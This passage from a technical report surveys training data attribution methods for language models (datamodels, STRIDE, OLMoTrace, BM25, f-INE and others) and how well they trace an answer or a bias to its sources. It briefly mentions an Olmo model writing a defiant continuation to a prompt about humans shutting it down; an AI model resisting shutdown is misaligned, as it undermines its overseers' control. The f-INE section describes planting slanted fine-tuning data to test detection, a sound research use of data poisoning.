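| Datamodel weight, subsets of one half | 0.4 | 0.0016 |
| Datamodel weight, subsets of one tenth | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.08 |

A datamodel fitted to half-sized subsets would thus show almost no influence from a claim that the corpus repeats ten times. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at four subset sizes and found that each was better at predicting the effects of some kinds of removal and worse at others.

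The last row of the table comes from Data Shapley, a method that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Deng and colleagues group it with methods that average a document's contribution over many subsets. One way to calculate a Shapley value is to add the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and average the improvement each brings. Here, whichever of the two documents comes first adds 0.8 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each receives 0.4.

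Shapley values always add up to the total effect of the documents, here 0.8, however many there are. An auditor could therefore add up the values of one publisher's articles and get a meaningful total. But a document's Shapley value does not predict the effect of deleting it. Removing one of the ten documents would change nothing, even though its value is 0.08. An exact calculation also needs a result for every possible subset of the documents. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and each further document doubles that number. Heidari and colleagues instead estimate the values from a fitted datamodel, with no further training.

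### Following the training run

Unrolling methods avoid retraining by analyzing a single training run. Training is a chain of parameter updates, so calculus can show how the final output would change if any document's weight changed slightly. The result accounts for the learning rate at each step, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) and whether a document came early or late, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains. An influence function uses only the end of the run. SOURCE, the method in that paper, reduces the computation by dividing the run into a few segments. Its main assumption, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), is that gradients and curvature stay statistically the same within each segment.

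MAGIC calculates the slope exactly. It works backwards from the last training step, reloading the parameters and the batch at each step and adding up every document's contribution. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed a random 1 per cent of the data and reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model. The older methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and no better than chance on the language model. Ilyas and Engstrom made the test easier than usual by fixing the random starting values and the order of the data, which removes training noise. Removing so little data also helps, because MAGIC extrapolates along a straight line. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed.

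MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. It also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in document weights, which many standard training recipes do not. Chen and colleagues tried to use fewer passes by measuring mixtures of queries. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their best method scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on a small fine-tuned language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for a full set of passes.

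The cost per query may matter less for tracing a bias, because one pass can measure any weighted sum of queries. An auditor could average a model's slant over 500 questions and trace that average in a single pass. For Olmo 3's largest model, the pass would still cost roughly $8 million to $14 million and require the developer's full training setup. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying calculation, applied it to models of up to 2 billion parameters.

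### STRIDE

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, aim for the same kind of answer as a datamodel at a small fraction of the cost. They replace each retrained model with a small adjustment to one finished model:

1. Assign every training example at random to 10 of 1,000 overlapping subsets. With 11.4 million examples, the number in their largest test, each subset holds about 114,000.
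2. Freeze the model and learn one adjustment per subset. The adjustment uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes while processing a text, to shift its predictions. Training rewards adjustments that improve predictions on the subset's own text, leave predictions on other text alone, and have effects that add up across subsets.
3. Run the query through the model with each adjustment in turn and record how much the loss falls. This gives 1,000 readings.
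4. Find a short list of examples whose scores, added up within each subset, come close to the readings.

The last step can work even with 11.4 million unknowns and only 1,000 readings, and a smaller case shows why. In this case, 100 documents are numbered from 00 to 99 and sorted into 30 subsets of ten documents each: ten subsets by first digit, ten by last digit, and ten by the last digit of the two digits' sum. Each document is in three subsets, and no two documents share more than one. Suppose only documents 27 and 61 influence the answer, with strengths of 3 and 1.

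| Subset | Reading |
|---|---|
| First digit 2 | 3 |
| Last digit 7 | 3 |
| Sum ending in 9 | 3 |
| First digit 6 | 1 |
| Last digit 1 | 1 |
| Sum ending in 7 | 1 |
| The other 24 subsets | 0 |

Document 21 belongs to two of the subsets that react, but its digits add up to 3, and the subset for that sum reads 0, which rules it out. The same check rules out every document except 27 and 61, so 30 readings are enough to find two documents among 100. The number of readings grows slowly with the size of the corpus. Dagli and colleagues estimate that finding 50 influential examples among 11.4 million takes on the order of 600 readings.

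This approach depends on effects adding up without cancelling, and on few documents having any effect. If 50 of the 100 documents mattered, nearly every subset would show an effect, and 30 measurements could not determine the strength of all 50. STRIDE would still return a short list. Dagli and colleagues set the penalty on scores at 80 per cent of the level that would make every score zero, and the typical list for a pretrained model had 53 to 56 examples. A short list is therefore weak evidence that few documents mattered. If thousands of documents each contributed slightly to a slant, an auditor using these settings might see only about 55 of them.

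### What the scores are worth

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on small language models of four sizes. For each size, they drew 256 random subsets, each with about 30 per cent of the pretraining data, and compared each method's predictions with the results of training on those subsets, over 500 queries. The other methods included LoGra, which compresses gradients, AirRep, which trains a text embedding to predict the effects of subsets, and GTE, a general-purpose text embedding.

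| Method | LDS, 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours at 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116 (projected) |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 (projected) |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |

STRIDE has the best scores and is much faster than its closest rivals, but its scores are low. The paper also reports another rank statistic, Kendall's tau, which is 0.128 for the largest model. This means that, given two subsets, STRIDE correctly predicts which will produce the higher loss about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Results also varied widely between queries, with a standard deviation of 0.131 around the mean of 0.167, so the predictions were close to useless for many queries.

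Training noise may partly explain the low correlation. If each subset had a single training run and the noise were as large as in the image test by Vary and colleagues, a measured correlation of 0.167 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.35. With the noise they found for GPT-2, the true correlation would be about 0.20. The noise could be relatively larger in pretraining, where random samples of a huge corpus are much alike. The size of the correction is unknown without a measurement of the noise in these models.

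A low LDS also doesn't show whether the first few documents on a list are right, because the score covers the whole ranking. Dagli and colleagues checked the top of the list with a test from Chang and colleagues, which trains the model for one extra step. They compared the effect of the 10, 20 or 50 highest-scoring examples with that of random ones. The twelve differences in log-probability per token were tiny, ranging from −0.0125 to +0.0055, and ten were negative. The paper treats negative values as a success, but it defines the difference as highest-scoring minus random, so a negative value should mean that the random examples helped more.

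STRIDE did better when the researchers planted a known cause in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on a dataset that contained 100 copies of each of several benchmark problems, then looked for a copy of each problem among the 100 highest and 100 lowest scores. STRIDE found one 33 per cent of the time and LoGra 62 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent or less by chance. The two methods together found one 74 per cent of the time. An auditor could reasonably use STRIDE to suggest documents worth checking, but a document's absence from its list is only weak evidence that it had no influence, and the scores alone cannot show that a particular newspaper caused a slant.

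### Does STRIDE measure causes?

STRIDE trains each adjustment to predict its subset's text better, without using any model trained with or without that subset. Retrained models appear only in the evaluation. This procedure supports Dagli and colleagues' statement that the adjustments need no retrained models, but it conflicts with their claim that STRIDE has a strong causal grounding because they fit the adjustments to the results of actual retraining.

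STRIDE therefore measures how an answer shifts when a small add-on to the finished model adapts to a body of text. This shift may resemble the effect of having trained on the text, but the add-on adjusts the model at one late layer, through only 32 numbers per token, whereas pretraining changes the whole network. Additivity is also partly built in, because part of STRIDE's training rewards it. Without that part, the LDS falls to between 0.09 and 0.11.

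The adjustments are also trained on very little of the corpus. The published settings specify 10,000 training steps, with eight subsets per step and two examples from each subset, for a total of 160,000 draws. If the largest test used these settings, at most 1.4 per cent of its 11.4 million examples helped train the adjustments for their own subsets. Any other example could receive a score only because it shared subsets with those examples.

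Shared wording may explain some of the top results. Given the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model wrote a defiant continuation, and the document STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown. The model may have drawn on that page, but the word "shutdown" is a simpler explanation for the match. GTE, which compares texts without using the language model, comes within 0.04 of STRIDE's score at the largest size and takes less than a third of the time.

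## What does searching the corpus for similar text show?

Text search methods such as GTE don't need gradients or retraining, so they can search a whole corpus while a user waits. Some find exact phrases, and others find passages with shared words or similar meaning.

### Exact matches in seconds

OLMoTrace is a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches all the training data, from pretraining to post-training. The paper *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that this data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

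Reading all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the team sorts the corpus in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that starts there. For a toy corpus consisting of "the old dam flooded the valley", the index has six entries:

1. dam flooded the valley
2. flooded the valley
3. old dam flooded the valley
4. the old dam flooded the valley
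5. the valley
6. valley

Suppose a model writes "the old dam burst". The toy corpus doesn't contain that phrase, but it would fall between entries 3 and 4 in the order. The entry that shares the longest opening with it must be one of those two neighbours. Entry 3 shares nothing and entry 4 shares "the old dam", so one lookup finds the longest match starting from the first word. The program repeats the lookup from "old", "dam" and "burst", then drops any match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves only "the old dam".

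Each lookup repeatedly halves the range left to search, so about 40 steps are enough even for trillions of tokens. Lookups from different starting words can also run at the same time. Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, and found that it took an average of 4.46 seconds. The machine had 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors.

Almost any short phrase occurs somewhere in a corpus this large, so the program keeps only the most distinctive matches. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For example, a match of three tokens that each make up one in 10,000 tokens of the corpus has a product of 10⁻¹², so it ranks ahead of a match of five tokens that each make up one in 100, which has a product of 10⁻¹⁰. No match can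 run past the end of a sentence. The program then fetches up to ten documents for each match, picking at random if there are more, and ranks them by the words they share with the whole conversation.

Users see the matching phrases highlighted in the answer, in stronger color where the documents look more relevant. A panel beside the answer shows an 80-token excerpt from each document, which users can expand to 500 tokens. Most pretraining documents come with the address of the original web page. Someone who reads that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair can therefore visit a page with the same words and judge whether to trust it.

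The tool covered three models in Ai2's online Playground when it launched in April 2025. It has also covered Olmo 3 since that model's release in November 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025). Ettinger and colleagues added Olmo 3.1 to the Playground the next month, but their announcement did not mention tracing. The method would work for any model whose operator has the full training data.

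### Phrases without their subject

Simon Willison tried OLMoTrace by asking Olmo 3-Think 32B for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly described him as a co-founder of Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about somebody else, and none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison. Pages like these may have taught the model how biographies usually sound, but they don't explain the invented jobs.

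The filter makes such results likely. It keeps a fixed number of matches for an answer of a given length, so a 458-token answer can get 23 matches even if they are all weak. A paragraph by someone who had never seen the corpus would get highlights too. Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, rate the documents for relevance, and it rated 63 per cent of the top-listed ones as relevant. The rest were on another topic, too broad, or had too little content to judge.

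Small changes in wording also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method, on a 100-point scale where higher scores mean the true source ranked nearer the top. Each new name broke the match, leaving short pieces that many other programs share.

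When looking for bias, it matters which part of an answer matches the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Of the matched tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the imbalance. Even so, someone trying to trace why the model condemned an action would find few matches for the decision itself.

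Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or as evidence or citations for it. Their warning is a better guide than the launch announcement, in which Ai2 promised "the data traces required for AI governance, auditing, and regulation".

### Shared words and similar meaning

BM25, the formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank its documents, doesn't need an exact phrase. It gives a document points for each query word it contains, in any order. The points depend on how rare the word is and how often the document uses it. In a corpus of N documents, a word that appears in n of them has a rarity of about ln(N/n). If a document of average length uses the word f times, BM25 with common settings adds

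rarity × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

Suppose "Carleton" appears in 100 documents of a million-document corpus, and "college" appears in 50,000. Their rarity scores are 9.2 and 3.0. A document that mentions "Carleton" once gets 9.2 points for it, while one that uses "college" ten times gets only 5.9, because each repetition adds less than the one before. Longer documents get fewer points for the same count, since they contain more words overall.

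BM25 treats "physician" and "doctor" as unrelated. Embedding search avoids this by using a separate neural network, trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chang and colleagues used an embedding called Gecko, with 768 numbers per passage, while TrackStar stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, or 87 terabytes in total.

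A search for text with a similar meaning often finds text that only shares a topic. "The bridge opened in 1962" and "The bridge opened in 1926" may have nearly identical embeddings, but only the first supports an answer that gives the year as 1962.

### Invented facts with known sources

To test whether a search finds the supporting document or merely one on the same topic, researchers need to know in advance which document is the right one. A model might have learned a real fact from any of thousands of pages, so *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses invented facts that a model should have learned only from its benchmark, FakeWiki. The benchmark has 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and events. The researchers had language models write the articles, removed near-copies and discarded titles that seemed to refer to something real. They then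 trained nine existing models, with 1.1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and asked them five short questions about each article.

The title refers to an idea Jaron Lanier has promoted for years, that people deserve credit, and perhaps payment, when a digital service depends on what they made. The benchmark tests only whether a method can find the document that supports an answer.

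Each article also has rewritten versions. Some change the wording but keep the facts, and count as correct sources. Others, called anti-documents, keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but remove or alter the facts needed for the answers. For example, if an article says that Ines Tarrow built a lighthouse in 1874, its anti-document might describe the same lighthouse and coast without naming the builder. A search that matches only on topic will rank both the article and its anti-document highly.

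The team put the questions plainly and in four disguised forms, and counted how often a correct source appeared among a method's top ten results:

| Form of the question | Best of eleven text searches | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
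| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns to match answers with their sources, using text embeddings and the language model's internal activations. The team trained it on 80 per cent of the articles, with anti-documents as examples of wrong matches, and tested it on the rest. This training requires many answers with known sources, which real corpora do not provide. SteerFuse does not need this training. It compares the activations that a document produces in the model with a rough numerical summary of the answer, then combines the result with an embedding search. The activations added little, since about 96 per cent of the benefit of combining the two came from the embedding search.

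The eleven text searches did not include BM25. Only those using MinHash compared words directly, by estimating what share of their word sequences two texts have in common. That share is tiny when a short answer is compared with a whole article, which helps explain why MinHash almost never found the source for the two largest models. The results therefore show that embedding searches struggle with disguised questions, but not how well BM25 would have done. The embedding searches also relied heavily on the question. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain questions, the search tool BGE found a correct source 4.3 per cent of the time from the answer alone and 33.3 per cent of the time when it also had the question.

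FakeWiki measures whether a document supports an answer, even though the researchers control the training. The models appear to have trained on the anti-documents too, and an anti-document could make a model more likely to produce the right name without stating the fact. The benchmark would still count that document as wrong. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused an answer, and they present their methods as aids for human reviewers, not as a way to assign legal responsibility. If a company paid authors by such a ranking, it would reward those who had stated a fact, whether or not the model had learned it from them.

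### A model designed to explain itself

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs instead built the means of explanation into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which can link any part of its output to words in the prompt, to human-readable concepts and to training data. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. It then added a layer near the end of the network that represents those concepts, along with a channel for information they don't capture. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so a user can see how much a concept added and strengthen or weaken it.

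Steerling-8B links its output to training data less directly than to concepts, by retrieving training text similar to the output. This retrieval doesn't estimate how the output would have changed if the model had been trained without that text. A user could learn exactly how much a concept such as "official statements" contributed to an answer without learning which documents led the model to rely on such statements.

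### Finding the fact and changing the model

Chang and colleagues show that support and influence can differ greatly. They searched all 365 million of their largest model's training passages for 5,415 facts, and measured influence by taking one extra training step.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
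| Gecko embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

In a separate search limited to Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state each fact raised the probability by only 0.52 per cent, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90 per cent.

BM25 can be better at finding passages that support an answer, and TrackStar at finding passages that influence it, because some passages make an answer more likely without stating it. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, and it may have strengthened a link between the first name and Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages repeated the answer many times. When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language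 of the word "Présent", one highly ranked page consisted mostly of notices that an entry was "only available in English" and other languages.

Conversely, a passage can state a fact and barely change the finished model, because the model has already learned it. Chang and colleagues suggest that this happens with very common facts, which models learn early in training. The pages from which the model first learned the fact may have had a large effect at the time, but one more training step at the end would not show it. The test shows which text would still push the model towards an answer, and this may not be the text it learned the answer from.

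The gap narrowed but did not close as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters. The narrowing suggests that better models rely more on text that contains the answer. If the trend continues, text search could become a fair guide to influence for simple facts in much larger models. A slant is harder to search for because it may not correspond to any one sentence.

Of 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, only 28.5 per cent had a passage among TrackStar's top results that stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. For the others, the top passages mostly matched part of a name, so the model was probably guessing. A search for the source of a false claim may therefore find nothing, because nobody wrote the claim.

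### What a match can prove

A word-for-word match proves that the phrase was in the training data, and in an open corpus anyone can read the document around it. A search can also rule out an article as a direct source if the article isn't in the corpus, though the model may have learned from pages that quoted or paraphrased it.

A match can't prove that the matched text caused the answer, because the search depends only on the words it receives. If a model trained on a different corpus wrote the same sentence, OLMoTrace would return the same documents. In one example from Liu and colleagues, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits in the corpus. Bilbo Baggins shouts that line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and many other pages quote it, so the model might have written it without the fan fiction.

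## Are the documents that score highest the real causes?

An influence score, unlike a text match, depends on the trained model, so it could in principle identify the documents that caused an answer. Checking this requires a case where we know what text the model learned from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Under the Influence* by deleting the text and retraining the model.

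### Deleting the evidence

Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a property that a sentence either has or lacks, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("himself", "themselves"). Remove every sentence with that property from the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and a second on what is left.
3. Show both models pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep a pair only if the full model gives the correct sentence the higher probability and the second model does not.
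4. For each remaining pair, rank training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The third step drops anything that the second model learned from other text. The fourth step ranks training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. A training sentence about injured boys makes both sentences more likely, so most of its effect cancels, while one that links "boy" to "himself" keeps its score.

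The team trained models of the GPT-2 type, the largest with 356 million parameters, on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It then ranked a sample of 5 million sentences with K-FAC, TrackStar and plain gradient similarity. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns:

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after deletion | Top ten sentences with the pattern (K-FAC) |
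|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% | 30% |

These shares are approximate because the filters made mistakes. In a hand check, the filter for the first pattern caught 78 per cent of the true cases, and the filter for questions caught 62 per cent. A top-ranked sentence that had the pattern still counted as a failure if the filter missed it.

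Facts were harder to trace. The team used multiple-choice questions, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, and included only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. It deleted every sentence that contained both names, and those that contained only one if that name was not very common. TrackStar did best. For the facts that the second model then got wrong, 35 per cent of TrackStar's top ten sentences contained both names in Common Corpus, and 26 per cent did in a separate model trained on Wikipedia. Both figures are far above chance, since few of the 5 million sentences contain either name.

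The full Wikipedia model answered correctly on 659 facts, and the model trained without the supporting sentences was still correct on 398 of those. It may have used sentences that the filter missed, or guessed from the sound of a name.

All ten of the sentences that BM25 ranked highest for reflexive pronouns contained one, even though BM25 doesn't use the model. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on everything else. The pronouns were easy to find by matching words, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun. Subtracting one BM25 score from the other therefore amounts to searching for "himself", and the team had defined the property as containing such a word. A method can do well on this test without detecting any influence.

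The researchers also found that the top tens nearly always contained more of the property when the model had learned a pair from the deleted sentences than when it had not. The difference was small for reflexives and questions, so the rankings for those two patterns may partly reflect shared words.

### Top sentences without the property

Most of the highest-scoring sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern being tested were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it connects "boy" with the masculine pronoun "his", which could help a model choose "himself" over "herself".

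In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent named both. Some of the single-name sentences were probably real causes. Removing a set of sentences had made the model lose the fact, and that set included many single-name sentences, some of which the team counted as failures.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gives more direct evidence from another retraining experiment, which removed certain sentences from a model's Persian training text. When only the sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact were removed, the model scored 30.1 per cent on those facts in Persian. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered the score to 24.4 per cent, about the same as the English base model's 24.1 per cent. Removing a similar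 amount of other text made almost no difference. Sentences that named the subject without the object had therefore helped to teach the fact, perhaps because the object appeared in the next sentence.

Other top sentences look more like scoring errors. In the Wikipedia model, 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They did not retrain the model with only the top-ranked single-name sentences removed, so their results cannot show how many of these were causes and how many were artefacts of the scoring.

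The scores look better when averaged. For most combinations of pattern, method and corpus size, sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest. But K-FAC failed even this test on reflexives, and plain gradient similarity failed it on both reflexives and words like "anymore".

A smaller check suggests why averages are safer than single rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three versions of EK-FAC. The version Grosse and colleagues used compresses only the query gradients, while the other two compress the gradients of both queries and training sentences. Depending on the pattern, the correlation between the rankings was as low as 0.20 and never above 0.75. Yet each version's share of top ten sentences with the right pattern was at most 6 percentage points below the best version's. Two versions of the same method can therefore rank different sentences highest, even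 though those sentences are mostly of the same kind. The comparison used only 16 pairs for each pattern.

### Another run, another ranking

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between the models. Of 1,000 reflexive pairs, 354 were answered correctly only by the full model, and 103 only by the model trained without reflexive pronouns. If chance errors are equally common in both directions, the full model's advantage on about 100 of the 354 pairs kept for the test may have had nothing to do with the deleted sentences.

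With the smallest corpus, 68 million tokens, the counts were 276 and 312, so the deletion did no visible harm. Yet the top-ten lists contained more reflexives on small corpora than on large ones. A high share of reflexives on small corpora is therefore poor evidence that the method found what the model had learned from.

The order of the training documents can also change their scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier under two conditions that differed only in the order of the first two images of one class. Standard methods gave the same image a high score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. This is probably because the first image of a class changes the model a lot, while the second partly repeats what the model has already learned. Similarly, if two newspapers reported the same event, which one appeared to have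 taught the model about it could depend on the order in which the model saw them.

Panda and colleagues propose defining influence as a statistical test. Suppose someone trains many models with a document and many without it, and measures the same output in each. If the two sets of measurements overlap almost completely, the document has little influence, because nobody could tell from the output whether a given model had been trained on it. Under certain assumptions about training, the difference reduces to a single number, μ, which is the distance between the centres of two bell curves divided by their width. An observer shown one model's output can only guess which group the model came from when μ = 0, but can identify the group correctly 84 per cent of the time with the best rule when μ = 2.

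A document's average effect can hide how much that effect varies between training runs. If removing document A always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing document B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, their average effects are equal. A developer who trains only one model should remove A, since removing B will probably change nothing. But if the developer trains 20 models and keeps the best, removing B is better, because there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one run will gain the full point.

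Training hundreds of models to measure μ would take too much compute, so f-INE estimates it from one run. At many points during training, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of random batches, some that include the document and some that do not. It then measures how easily the results for the two kinds of batch can be told apart. μ is defined in terms of retrained models, but f-INE's estimate, like STRIDE's, involves no retraining.

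The team tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each of two topics, Joe Biden and abortion, they added 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers to a small fine-tuning dataset. After training, negative answers to test questions rose by 40 and 60 per cent. On average over three runs, f-INE placed more than 60 per cent of the planted Biden instructions in the top fifth of its ranking. LESS, an established method that averages gradient similarity over the run, placed 44 per cent there, and a random ranking would place 20 per cent. Across the three runs, f-INE's scores also varied 64 per cent less, relative to their size.

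One planted answer was a story about Biden's childhood that turned sceptical only near the end. Its gradient matched the query strongly at only a few points in training. LESS averages over those points and the rest, so it gave the story a score of 0.04, while f-INE gave it 2.64. f-INE is therefore useful for finding subtle slant, but an auditor using it would still have to read a fifth of the dataset and would miss more than a third of the planted examples.

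### Noise is not always failure

Suppose removing a document lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.01 on average, while chance makes individual training runs vary by about 0.1. A researcher would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. Comparing one run with another would mostly measure chance, so even perfect influence scores would seem to fail.

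Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They treat each training run as a random draw from all the models that a dataset could produce, and ask how removing a document would change that range of models. In their experiments, influence methods could predict the range well even though no method could predict a particular retrained model. Some documents mainly affect how much the models vary. In a small regression task, removing one data point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions much more variable.

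Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a better justification than the usual one, which assumes that the training error has a single lowest point. They prove that, with suitably shrinking training steps, the exact slope an unrolling method calculates along a training run approaches the influence formula as training continues, even when the error has many low points. There are exceptions where the error surface is flat in some directions. In their test on a regression task, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 0.9 late in training.

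The proof supports treating influence scores as estimates of a tendency across many possible models. As with datamodels, though, an auditor usually cares about only one of those models. The proof also doesn't cover training runs that stop early, which include most language model training.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model generates its own training examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether gradient scores could separate the generated examples that taught a behaviour from the others, where a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result for one model was 0.624, but it fell to 0.526, with a margin of error that included 0.5, when the researchers generated a fresh set of examples from the same saved model. The probability the model assigned to its own text worked at least as well as any gradient score before the researchers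 adjusted for it. A single attribution run is therefore weak evidence about where a trait came from in this kind of post-training.

### Errors along the training run

Some errors would remain even if training involved no randomness. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that follow a training run step by step. They removed one example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run exactly as before, and compared the actual change in the output with the predicted change.

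The largest avoidable error came from using the wrong update rule. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, in which each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers now nearly always use AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If one parameter's gradients are usually around 10 and another's around 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first about 100 times as far, while AdamW moves both about equally. AdamW also keeps running averages of past gradients, so a document keeps affecting updates after its own batch.

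Deng and colleagues derived a version of the calculation for AdamW and tested each version at three learning rates:

| Model and training | Rank correlation, old formula | Rank correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from approximating each training update as linear. This adds a small error at every step, and the errors build up until the end of training. Larger learning rates make each error bigger. Scores were close to perfect for examples seen just before the end of training and worse for earlier ones.

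Tracing what a model learned in pretraining would be harder, because pretraining usually involves higher learning rates and far more steps than the fine-tuning in these tests. A slant the model picked up from an article in the first month of training would be harder to trace than the same slant picked up on the last day. Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate the error of each score without retraining. On small image classifiers, the rank correlation between these estimates and the true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. If the method works for language models, auditors could at least tell which scores to distrust.

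### Five claims and the evidence for them

People often say that a document "matters" without saying in what sense. Matlin and colleagues separate five claims that attribution studies tend to run together. The table applies them to the earlier example of a ministry's articles about a dam:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What this still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's articles contributed to the answer | Influence estimates for a stated query and a stated change to the data | Whether these articles would be useful in later training |
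| Their official tone explains the contribution | Reading the articles and comparing rival explanations, such as shared words | Whether the model depends on tone |
| The same relationship holds in new cases | Correct predictions of results that played no part in finding it | Whether changing the data would have the expected effect, if the predictions were only about scores |
| Changing the articles will improve answers | A comparison that isolates the change and also checks for harm to other answers | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work for another model |
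| The articles shaped how the model computes its answer | Separate evidence connecting the data, the model's internal representations and its behaviour | What data to use next |

Researchers don't have to establish the claims in order. For example, a developer might find that halving the ministry's share of the corpus makes the model's answers more balanced, without learning why. That result would support the fourth claim but leave the second unproved.

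Most attribution results support only the first claim, but people often treat them as support for the fourth. In one study that Matlin and colleagues discuss, deleting the documents that scored highest for toxicity barely reduced the model's toxicity.

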